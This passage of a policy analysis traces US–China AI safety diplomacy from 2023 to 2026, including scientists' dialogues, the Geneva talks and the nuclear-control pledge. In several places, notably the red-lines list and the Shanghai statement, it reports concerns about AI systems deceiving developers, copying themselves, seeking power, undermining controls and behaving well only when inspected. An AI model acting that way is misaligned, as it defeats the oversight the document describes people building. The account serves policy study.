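An unnamed negotiator who attended the talks said the organizers had briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Firstpost makes the stronger claim that the meetings "received support" from these governments. The Chinese embassy in London told the Financial Times only that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance and develop standards by broad consensus. So Beijing probably tolerated the meetings, but there is no sign that it gave the Chinese participants a message to deliver. The press accounts don't name these participants, so outsiders can't check whether any of them sat on an expert committee.

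Firstpost also reports that the talks contributed to a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July and to the British summit in November, but it doesn't identify any proposal that the participants passed on to either meeting.

### Scientists at Ditchley Park

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio, who, like Yao, has won the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, who teaches at Berkeley. FAR AI, a non-profit research group, organized and facilitated the meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

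At an IDAIS meeting, scientists and a few governance specialists discuss the risks in private and then sign a joint statement, which the organizers publish in English and Chinese. At the next two meetings, in Beijing in March 2024 and Venice that September, the scientists also presented their statement to officials or policymakers on the second day. The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, reports that senior Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about a proposal for limits that AI developers must never cross. It doesn't name the officials, and an official risks little by praising a statement in front of famous visitors. The Safe AI Forum now supports the series and takes no money from companies that develop AI.

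One of its founders, Fynn Heide, signed the Ditchley statement and co-wrote IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to running such meetings. The guide advises organizers to choose participants who will engage constructively and to split them into working groups if the discussion gets stuck. That is sensible if the aim is an agreed text, but choosing participants this way also means that the Chinese scientists at Ditchley were not a random sample of Chinese opinion. Their agreement with Western colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how many of their peers at home shared their fears.

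The original release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists 19 signatories. Four of them worked at institutions in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, who chaired the state-backed laboratory BAAI. Zeng sat on the science ministry's expert committee, so he at least had a regular way to reach officials, but none of the four could commit the government. Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who have stronger backgrounds in policy, did not sign the 2023 statement but signed the Beijing statement the following March.

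The Ditchley signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They proposed several measures:

- Developers should have to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies.
- Governments should monitor large data centers, keep track of AI incidents and require independent audits of the most advanced models.
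- Governments should define "red lines", and anyone running a system that crosses one should have to shut it down at once, along with every copy.
- Developers of the most advanced models should show regulators, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross these lines.
- Companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The Chinese text is slightly stronger than the English in places. The English says that AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese says that it will. The Chinese also says that developers "must" prove their systems safe to get regulators' approval, while the English says they "should" satisfy the regulators. These differences may just be loose translation, but they don't suggest that the Chinese signatories softened the text for readers at home.

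### How many dialogues there were

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, built a database of semi-official and unofficial talks between China and Western countries. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, it counted eight dialogues focused on AI since 2022. Only two, including IDAIS, dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models and specialized systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering.

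Concordia apparently counted series of talks rather than individual meetings, since it treats IDAIS, which had met twice by then, as one dialogue. It compared the two frontier dialogues with more than 40 US–China dialogues on all subjects. The comparison is slightly inexact because the frontier count includes talks with other Western countries, but frontier safety was clearly a small part of the whole. Most participants in the AI dialogues specialized in foreign policy or the military, and Concordia found few academic scientists, company representatives or experts in related risks such as biological weapons.

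A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reported a dozen unofficial and semi-official discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. That is four more than Concordia counted, but the two counts start in different years and the column may have counted individual meetings, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that four new dialogues began.

### China at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had been an AI scientist. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders thought their invitation had come at the last minute. For the 2025 summit in Paris, they received an early, leader-level invitation and sent a vice premier. Wu's modest rank may therefore reflect how Britain handled the invitation as much as how seriously Beijing took the subject.

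At the opening session, Wu stressed that AI must remain under human control and that developing countries needed a greater say. Unlike the Chinese scientists at Ditchley, he was a serving official representing his government. China then signed the declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union.

That signature committed the Chinese government, but to very little. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about their plans, and each country may choose its own approach. Wu's ministry also did not lead on China's binding AI rules.

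On the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a separate statement on testing models, which was the summit's most practical agreement. UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the governments involved. Its absence could have been Britain's choice, China's, or both.

### The scientists' text and the governments' text

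The organizers released the Ditchley statement on October 31, the day before the summit opened. The two documents allow an early comparison of what Chinese experts and the Chinese government would sign on the same subject.

| Subject | Ditchley statement | Bletchley declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "Existential risk to humanity" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Loss of control | Systems may "escape human control altogether" | "Unintended issues of control" |
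| Duties of developers | Compulsory registration, outside audits and proof of safety | A strong responsibility for safety, including testing; voluntary openness about plans |
| Red lines | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one | None |
| Safety research | At least a third of companies' AI research budgets | Support for research, with no figure |
| International cooperation | A coordination process and a network of safety institutions | An inclusive research network and further summits |
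| Poorer countries | Sharing the benefits of AI with all humanity | Help with building AI capacity and closing the digital divide |

The scientists and the governments both thought the most advanced models carried special dangers, including deliberate misuse and loss of control, and both wanted more shared research. They differed mainly over remedies. The scientists wanted regulators to be able to stop a system, while the governments left each country to decide what to do.

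Every government at Bletchley had to accept the declaration's wording, and any government other than China could have objected to compulsory registration or red lines. The wording therefore does not show that Beijing considered its scientists' proposals and rejected them. Wu's speech is better evidence of China's own priorities, and he put human control near the top.

China was already doing more on registration than the declaration asked for. Baidu and Zhipu AI had registered their chatbots with the authorities by the end of August 2023, two months before Ditchley, and *The State of AI Safety in China* counts at least 117 registered generative AI products by the following spring. But the Cyberspace Administration had built this system mainly to control political content, while the scientists wanted registration for models that might help terrorists or escape human control. An American who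 noticed that Chinese scientists and regulators both favored registration could easily have overestimated how much they agreed.

The documents give little reason to think that the Ditchley scientists influenced the declaration. Diplomats had presumably settled most of its wording before the scientists published their statement. Britain had also gathered views from many other people, and the UK Government's summary of the summit mentions earlier discussions hosted by the Royal Society, the British Academy and others. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, includes the Ditchley statement among unofficial texts that "have informed" later official negotiations. Zeng and the others could have passed on their ideas privately, but the dates make it unlikely that they changed much of the Bletchley declaration.

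Influence through Chinese channels is easier to trace. Sheehan finds that principles written by the science ministry's expert committees shaped the language of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, proposals that Beijing announced in October 2023. If officials and scientists used similar words that autumn, they may have been drawing on the same Chinese documents from years earlier.

In January 2024, less than three months after the scientists published their Ditchley statement, Premier Li Qiang was asked about AI governance at Davos and talked about "red lines" that AI must not cross. He may have got the idea from advisers who had read the statement. But Chinese officials have long used the phrase about Taiwan and other subjects, so it is weak evidence of influence on its own, and Li did not propose the shutdown rules that the scientists had attached to their red lines.

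### The agreement at Woodside

President Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in mid-November 2023. According to the US government's summary of the meeting, they agreed on the need to address the dangers of advanced AI and make AI safer. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) later described this as agreement on the need to bring together government experts from the two countries.

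Xi himself represented China at Woodside, and he could commit the government to almost anything. There had been rumors of a concrete agreement on AI, but the meeting produced none, according to CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank. The leaders promised only to set up a working group for talks, and by late April 2024 the two governments had made little progress in deciding what it would do.

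Even so, the promise gave officials in both capitals a reason to prepare positions on AI risk and pick people to present them, which the earlier meetings in Geneva and at Ditchley could not do. It did not guarantee the scientists a seat, since the leaders had called for government experts. In April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said during a visit to China that the talks would cover the risks of advanced AI and how best to manage them, and Beijing confirmed that they would start soon. The two delegations met in Geneva on May 14.

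## The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in a Geneva hotel and lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side. According to The Japan Times (2024), both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

The two governments issued no joint statement, but Washington had not expected one. A US official said beforehand that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim for "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* that the delegations would also discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety". The lack of an agreement is therefore weak evidence that the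 talks failed. The lack of further talks is stronger evidence. The same US official had expected more rounds, but by September 2026, as Xiao pointed out, the two governments had gone more than two years without another official conversation on AI.

### Who went to Geneva

The two governments gave matching accounts of who attended. The table combines summaries from the White House (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, the latter translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

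| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| Agencies | White House (National Security Council), State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

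The last Chinese body on the list is a Party organization. China has historically left most diplomacy to state organizations. Sheehan thinks it would be good for more Party commissions to attend, since they hold the real power.

Neither government listed its defense ministry among its participants. The United States sent its Commerce Department, which enforces American export controls, but China did not list its Ministry of Commerce, which also deals with export controls.

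Neither list includes outside experts such as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Both men sit on the science ministry's expert committee, and the ministry could have asked for their advice before the meeting, but neither government has described any such preparation.

### Two summaries of the same meeting

Each government published its own readout, or summary, of the meeting. China's wording below comes from the government's English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

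| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Safety | AI must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" for countries to enjoy its benefits | AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair"; it brings both opportunities and risks |
| World rules | Continue to build global consensus; no mention of the UN's role | The UN should be the "main channel" |
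| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open, as part of managing competition | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |
| Left out | China's complaint about restrictions | America's complaint about misuse |

In its readout, each government reported the complaint it had made but left out the one it had received. PBS presented both complaints together the next day.

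The complaints are also vague. The White House did not say what misuse it had in mind, and the Chinese ministry did not name export controls, though it was almost certainly referring to them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and China-US Focus reports that the Chinese delegation in Geneva tried to get such limits reversed. Geopolitechs translates the ministry's complaint as "restrictions and pressure", while the government's version uses the stronger phrase "restrictions and repression".

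### Why the talks achieved little

Center has since blamed Beijing. He told NPR that the Americans took the presidents' instructions seriously while the Chinese, though professional and courteous, played "for geopolitical advantage" (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). Four people who attended gave a similar account to the Los Angeles Times, saying that the Chinese officials dismissed the fear of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

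Two other Biden officials disagree about why. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. He also thinks they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at most intellectual work, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested. He says China's technologists follow American AI closely and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different path.

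Some evidence supports Remler's view. Two months earlier, at China's annual legislative session in March 2024, Yang's own minister, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, said that AI safety included ensuring human control, making systems more predictable and assessing their risks, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. So the idea was familiar at the Foreign Ministry. The Chinese officials in Geneva may have considered Wang's words a general principle with no urgent use, or they may have been unwilling to discuss the danger with a government that was restricting China's access to chips.

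A Chinese official could also reasonably object to being accused of changing the subject. If Washington proposes talks on managing advanced AI while trying to keep China from building it, the restrictions are relevant to whether China should trust the proposal. That would not justify refusing to discuss loss of control, but it makes Center's contrast between a serious side and a cynical one look too simple, and Center was judging the work of a delegation he had led.

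Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs Brookings' China center, spreads the blame more widely. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the talks "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results because diplomats had not prepared the meeting properly. The two governments had settled little by late April 2024, three weeks before the talks, which fits his account.

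Public comment in China was more favorable. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily, cited experts who called the dialogue a positive sign and a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's rules.

### Whether China sent the wrong people

Americans have also complained that Beijing sent diplomats instead of technical specialists. Karman Lucero of Yale pointed out in an essay in the Taipei Times (2024) that Yang was responsible for relations with a region of the world, while both American leaders specialized in policy on new technologies. Sheehan has a milder complaint, which is only about the choice of department. He thinks the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which coordinates the ministry's work on AI, would be a better choice to lead future talks.

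One reply is that foreign ministries normally lead first contacts between governments, and the State Department co-led the American delegation. China's Foreign Ministry also led AI talks with Britain a year later, and the science, industry, planning and internet agencies again attended, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The choice of a foreign ministry for Geneva was therefore probably not a snub aimed specifically at the Americans. But the head of the arms control department co-chaired the British talks, which supports Sheehan's narrower criticism.

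Those same four agencies were also in Geneva. The Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry both deal with testing models, so Beijing did not send only diplomats. How much these officials knew is less clear, because neither readout names them. The delegation had about nine people from six bodies, so most agencies can have sent only one or two. Those could have been people who run the tests or staff who handle foreign visitors.

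More specialists would have helped if the delegations had wanted to compare tests for dangerous abilities. But the dispute over chips was political, so specialists could have done little about it. Neither Yang nor an engineer from the industry ministry could have told the Americans what China would offer in return for looser chip controls.

### The scientists' red lines

Two months before Geneva, Chinese and Western scientists had found it much easier to agree that people could lose control of AI. The second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, turned the general call for red lines at Ditchley into a list of five:

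- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
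- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The rules on copying, power and deception concern systems that escape human control, a danger that Chinese officials reportedly dismissed in Geneva. Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed the statement, but their signatures were a poor guide to what Chinese diplomats would tell Americans in May 2024. An American who took the signatures as Beijing's position would have expected the Chinese delegation to raise these dangers itself. The two may have had some influence on Chinese policy over a longer period.

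The list also left governments with difficult questions. Programmers already use AI to help write the code for new AI, so regulators would have to decide how much help counts as a system improving itself. There is also no agreed measure of "unduly". The signatories wanted better tests and compulsory registration of powerful models, partly to make such lines enforceable.

In Venice that September, the scientists focused on how countries could respond together. They called AI safety a global public good and proposed agreements and institutions to help national authorities coordinate if an AI system caused or threatened a catastrophe. Once a model's abilities passed a set threshold, its developers would have to make a strong case that it was safe. The group also wanted independent research on verification, meaning methods for one country to check another's claims about its AI.

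Reliable verification would help with the worry about traps that Sullivan described. Chinese and American officials may each suspect that the other country wants theirs to slow down while its own companies secretly carry on. But in 2024 nobody had a proven way to inspect a company's training of an AI model without exposing the company's secrets.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and CISS on AI and national security had been running for more than four years by the time of the Geneva talks.

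Its agreed texts are modest. They include a glossary of AI terms, which matters because the Chinese term for AI safety also covers "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* defines safety as protection from harm that an AI system causes, and security as protection of the system from attack. If an American proposes cooperation on AI safety, meaning runaway models, a Chinese official might think of hackers stealing data. The officials in Geneva also had to discuss such definitions, and they had only one day for their whole agenda. According to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Brookings also published a report in 2026 on a common understanding of the AI risks from non-state actors such as terrorists.

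David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, told Hass in the podcast that it rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. He said officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. Hass said some rounds seemed to achieve nothing before a sudden improvement. If so, a single day of official talks was unlikely to produce much.

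While the diplomats were in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close government ties held another round of unofficial AI talks in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described these talks as going deeper than the official ones. That summer, Lucero argued in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that politics and institutions would keep constraining the official dialogue and that experts could achieve much more. Lucero's point about experts holds at least for shared definitions and research.

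### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments also cooperated at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI that the United States had drafted and that China and more than 100 other countries had co-sponsored. Most of it concerned economic development and the gap between rich and poor countries, but it also encouraged testing, outside reporting of misuse and sharing information about risks. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

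Neither resolution is binding and both deal only with civilian AI, so the two countries gave up little by co-sponsoring them. Still, American and Chinese diplomats had to accept each other's drafts, one two months before and the other two months after a meeting where they mostly traded complaints. Each text had something for the other side, since the American resolution included a good deal about development and the Chinese one contained no call to lift export controls.

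### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on November 16, 2024, in Lima. According to the American readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese readout contained the same points.

The commitment is a political promise, which each government recorded in its own summary of the meeting rather than in a treaty. It provides for no inspections or penalties, and either side could abandon it without breaking a legal obligation. But Xi made the commitment himself. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", meaning proof that the two countries could do something together on AI.

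The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's report that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Either military could still use AI to detect missile launches, judge whether an attack is real, or recommend targets. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a launch, the country would still have kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

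Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In May 2026 he proposed that the two governments agree on red lines for such systems and on more detailed ways to assess and control the risks, according to AI Safety in China. He also wanted Britain, France and Russia to make the same promise.

Beijing had been reluctant to make even this commitment. The United States, Britain and France had publicly made a similar one in 2022, and a State Department official urged China and Russia to match it in early May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks. In July China suspended official arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September China attended a conference in Seoul but did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed its document on military AI, which included human control over nuclear weapons.

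Differences in wording may help explain why Xi agreed two months later. The American, British and French commitment covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, and the Seoul document was worded similarly. That wording could cover the systems that warn a leader of an attack. The Lima sentence mentions only the decision, so it committed the Chinese army to less. Beijing may also have preferred a promise between two equals to a document drafted by other countries, or wanted to end the Biden years with a success. Chinese officials have not publicly explained the change, so these are guesses.

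### Whether unofficial talks prepared the statement

Inkstick reports that Americans and Chinese in earlier unofficial dialogues generally agreed that AI should not control the use of nuclear weapons. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a translated article from CSIS, researchers at Tsinghua also saw some consensus on basic principles for AI in defense, but they expected official talks to be more fruitful on other subjects, such as using AI against crime and terrorism. However, the only specific promise the two presidents made on AI in 2024 was about defense.

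MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings–CISS dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for the Geneva meeting. This is plausible, since some dialogue participants knew officials and had spent years on the same problems. But they cite no document or witness for the claim, and they don't extend it to Lima. They also describe Geneva as focused on military uses of AI, although the US official who previewed the meeting spoke of risk and safety in advanced systems, and neither side listed its defense ministry among the participants.

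Official contacts explain more of the nuclear agreement. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing it, and the officials there had at least said they shared the fear of a computer starting a nuclear war. The American readout from Lima presented the leaders' agreement on AI as building on the official dialogue and the two UN resolutions. Beijing could also have learned of the idea behind the nuclear agreement without a Chinese professor, because Washington had been advocating it openly since 2022.

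Governments might leave unofficial talks out of such accounts even when the talks had helped, since deniability is part of their appeal. But Hass and Edelman did not mention the nuclear statement when they discussed seven years of the Brookings–CISS dialogue in July 2026, though they had good reason to claim some credit. If the unofficial talks contributed, they most likely did so in a small way, by showing officials in both capitals that informed Chinese experts did not object to the principle, which would have made it safer to propose to Xi. To establish more than that, historians would need an internal Chinese report that passed the idea from one of these meetings to the leadership, or an official who remembered reading it.

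Biden had two months left in office. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them but found it not particularly interested.

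## Unofficial talks and a new Chinese safety association, December 2024 to March 2026

The Geneva talks had no second round, and neither government seems to have said publicly why. Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva without holding another meeting, so Trump's return to the White House explains the length of the gap better than its start.

Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the basis of much American policy on AI risks. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". An administration with this view had little reason to seek safety talks with Beijing. American policymakers also worried that technical cooperation could help China build more dangerous systems, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers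 Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study. The two governments spent much of 2025 fighting over tariffs, chips and rare earth minerals.

Chinese officials continued to call for cooperation. In March 2025 Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, warned that AI could open "Pandora's box" and said the two countries should work together on governing it. But Beijing risked little by making such appeals while Washington was unlikely to accept. Unofficial talks went on, and Chinese experts gained a new organization for meeting foreigners, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

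### The campaign for a Chinese institute

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and both test advanced models. Other countries followed, and several governments agreed to form a network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the agreement.

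The Biden administration planned to host the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need their own institute to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing their government to create one.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up publicly in June 2024 at a Beijing conference, where several Chinese panelists responded favorably to it in a discussion with the American physicist Max Tegmark. A month later, at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Supporters of an institute could now cite a Party decision, but the decision was ambiguous. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations",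 and the leaders had not said they wanted an institute.

By then several groups wanted control of the new body, and Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed for it through the late summer and autumn. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites were presented as belonging to China's national institute. Zeng Yi, who was especially active, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The name on the slide is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later took. Either the plan was already fairly advanced by September or Zeng was trying to get ahead of his rivals.

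The Chinese government did not decide in time for San Francisco. Nine countries and the European Union became the network's first members, and a few Chinese experts joined some of the meetings as individuals. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford's DigiChina project, lists three possible reasons for China's absence: the bureaucracy may have been slow, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared that they would found an institute and still not be invited. Sheehan's account supports the first reason without ruling out the others. According to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, members of the Chinese delegation in Paris believed the second and saw the network as an American effort to set common testing standards without China.

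Beijing eventually approved a network of existing institutions. Singer and colleagues think this spared the government from choosing one institution over the others. Geopolitechs says Beijing chose a network because no Chinese institution clearly led on safety and the government had not made up its mind. Both explanations could be true, since a government that can't decide between rivals has good reason to include most of them. Canada, France and India had also built their equivalents from existing institutions.

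### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its first public event on February 11, 2025, alongside the Paris summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute led by Andrew Yao. The association had eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
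- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID stands out because it had little previous connection to AI safety. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does some work for the defense industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among the many people concerned with safety. Zeng's Beijing safety institute is not a member of the association, but his employer, the Institute of Automation, is, and the association's website lists him as an expert.

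The association's founders tried to satisfy both foreign and domestic audiences. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese one. In Paris they presented a six-point proposal that called for the UN to be the central place for consultation and for the world's safety institutes to take an active part in discussing common risks. Beijing usually prefers to handle such subjects at the UN, so including the institutes was a concession to the countries that had set them up.

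The English version of the proposal also includes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential dangers, while the Chinese version includes only early warnings. Thresholds are a stronger demand because they require deciding in advance how dangerous a system must be before others are warned. The difference may again be due to loose translation, but here the English text is stronger, whereas at Ditchley the Chinese text was.

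Fu Ying became the association's best-known advocate, although its website does not list her. She described it in the South China Morning Post as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and admitted that few people saw much promise in scientific cooperation while political tensions were so high. She also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She argued that such models may be easier to misuse, but that outsiders can also find their faults more easily. Her argument also suited Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open models.

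### What "representing China" means

The association says on its website that it is "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with research institutions abroad. DigiChina examined the claim five days before the launch, when almost the only evidence was an unfinished English website and a few posts on Chinese social media. It identified the eight members and ten affiliated experts, but could not find a director, determine whether there would be a secretariat, or confirm that the association was a government office.

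Four months later, Singer and colleagues had much more evidence, including dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They considered the founders' claim of government support credible but could not say which agency had given it, only that it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission. They also found no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees.

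In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the planning commission, said at an association event in Shanghai that several institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), no official had publicly confirmed the government's support before. Sheehan wrote in 2026 that he and others had been told the association falls under the planning commission, though it is not formally part of the government. Huo's speech fits that account, but an official can praise an organization that his agency doesn't supervise, and nobody has published a document that sets out the relationship.

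The association therefore probably has permission to meet foreign institutes on China's behalf, unlike most Chinese universities. It has not shown that it can make commitments for a ministry. Even with the planning commission's support, its experts could not make the Cyberspace Administration adopt any test they agreed on with Americans.

The association may also lose its main role. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that this organization will replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. This had not clearly happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA organized a closed workshop on advanced AI and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua AIIG, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and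 Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026).

### Who tests the models

Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA itself tests models. Some of its members do, especially Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. Americans who want to compare methods would do better to talk to the people who run these tests than to the association's representatives.

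The Shanghai laboratory published the most detailed results in July 2025. With Concordia AI, it set out a procedure for managing severe risks, with warning signs and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-copying. Its researchers then checked 18 leading models against these limits. They used testing software from Britain's safety institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the Carnegie researchers. This is better evidence of shared methods than a joint statement, because a foreign scientist who knows the software can examine how the tests work.

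The same article describes Chinese safety work overall as much less mature than American work. The association has also relied on voluntary promises from companies. In December 2024 an industry alliance published safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CAICT released a revised version at the association's Shanghai event. The revision added a promise to take part in international exchanges but dropped specific references to AI agents and robots.

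Concordia reports that five companies joined the original 17, while AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Both can be right if the organizers kept listing companies that had signed only the first version. Signatures are weak evidence of what companies do. A few Chinese companies had signed similar international commitments at the Seoul and Paris summits, and AI Frontiers found that none of these companies had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven among companies outside China.

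### The Shanghai statement on deception

The IDAIS scientists held their fourth meeting in Shanghai from July 22 to 25, 2025, just before the World AI Conference there. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with two members of CnAISDA, the Shanghai laboratory and the Qi Zhi Institute. The participants focused on AI systems that deceive people and whether such systems could escape human control.

The earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described dangers in future systems. This time the signatories wrote that "some AI systems today already" show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' controls, and they gave examples. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* summarizes their three demands. Developers should have to test advanced models rigorously and keep monitoring them after release. Countries should agree on red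 lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate the checks. Researchers should look for ways to make AI safe from the start, rather than through safeguards added afterwards.

These red lines concern a system's behavior, which inspectors could test if they had access to the model. But a model that misleads its developers could also behave well during an inspection, so the scientists' evidence of deception makes their second demand harder to carry out.

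Of the 32 signatories, 15 were based in China, compared with four of the 19 at Ditchley. Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed. So did Wei Kai and a colleague from CAICT, the first people from that ministry research body to sign an IDAIS statement. Their signatures suggest that people who help write China's technical standards were willing to warn publicly about loss of control. Concordia saw a "growing consensus" in the statement, but its chief executive had signed it and the organizers had again chosen the guests.

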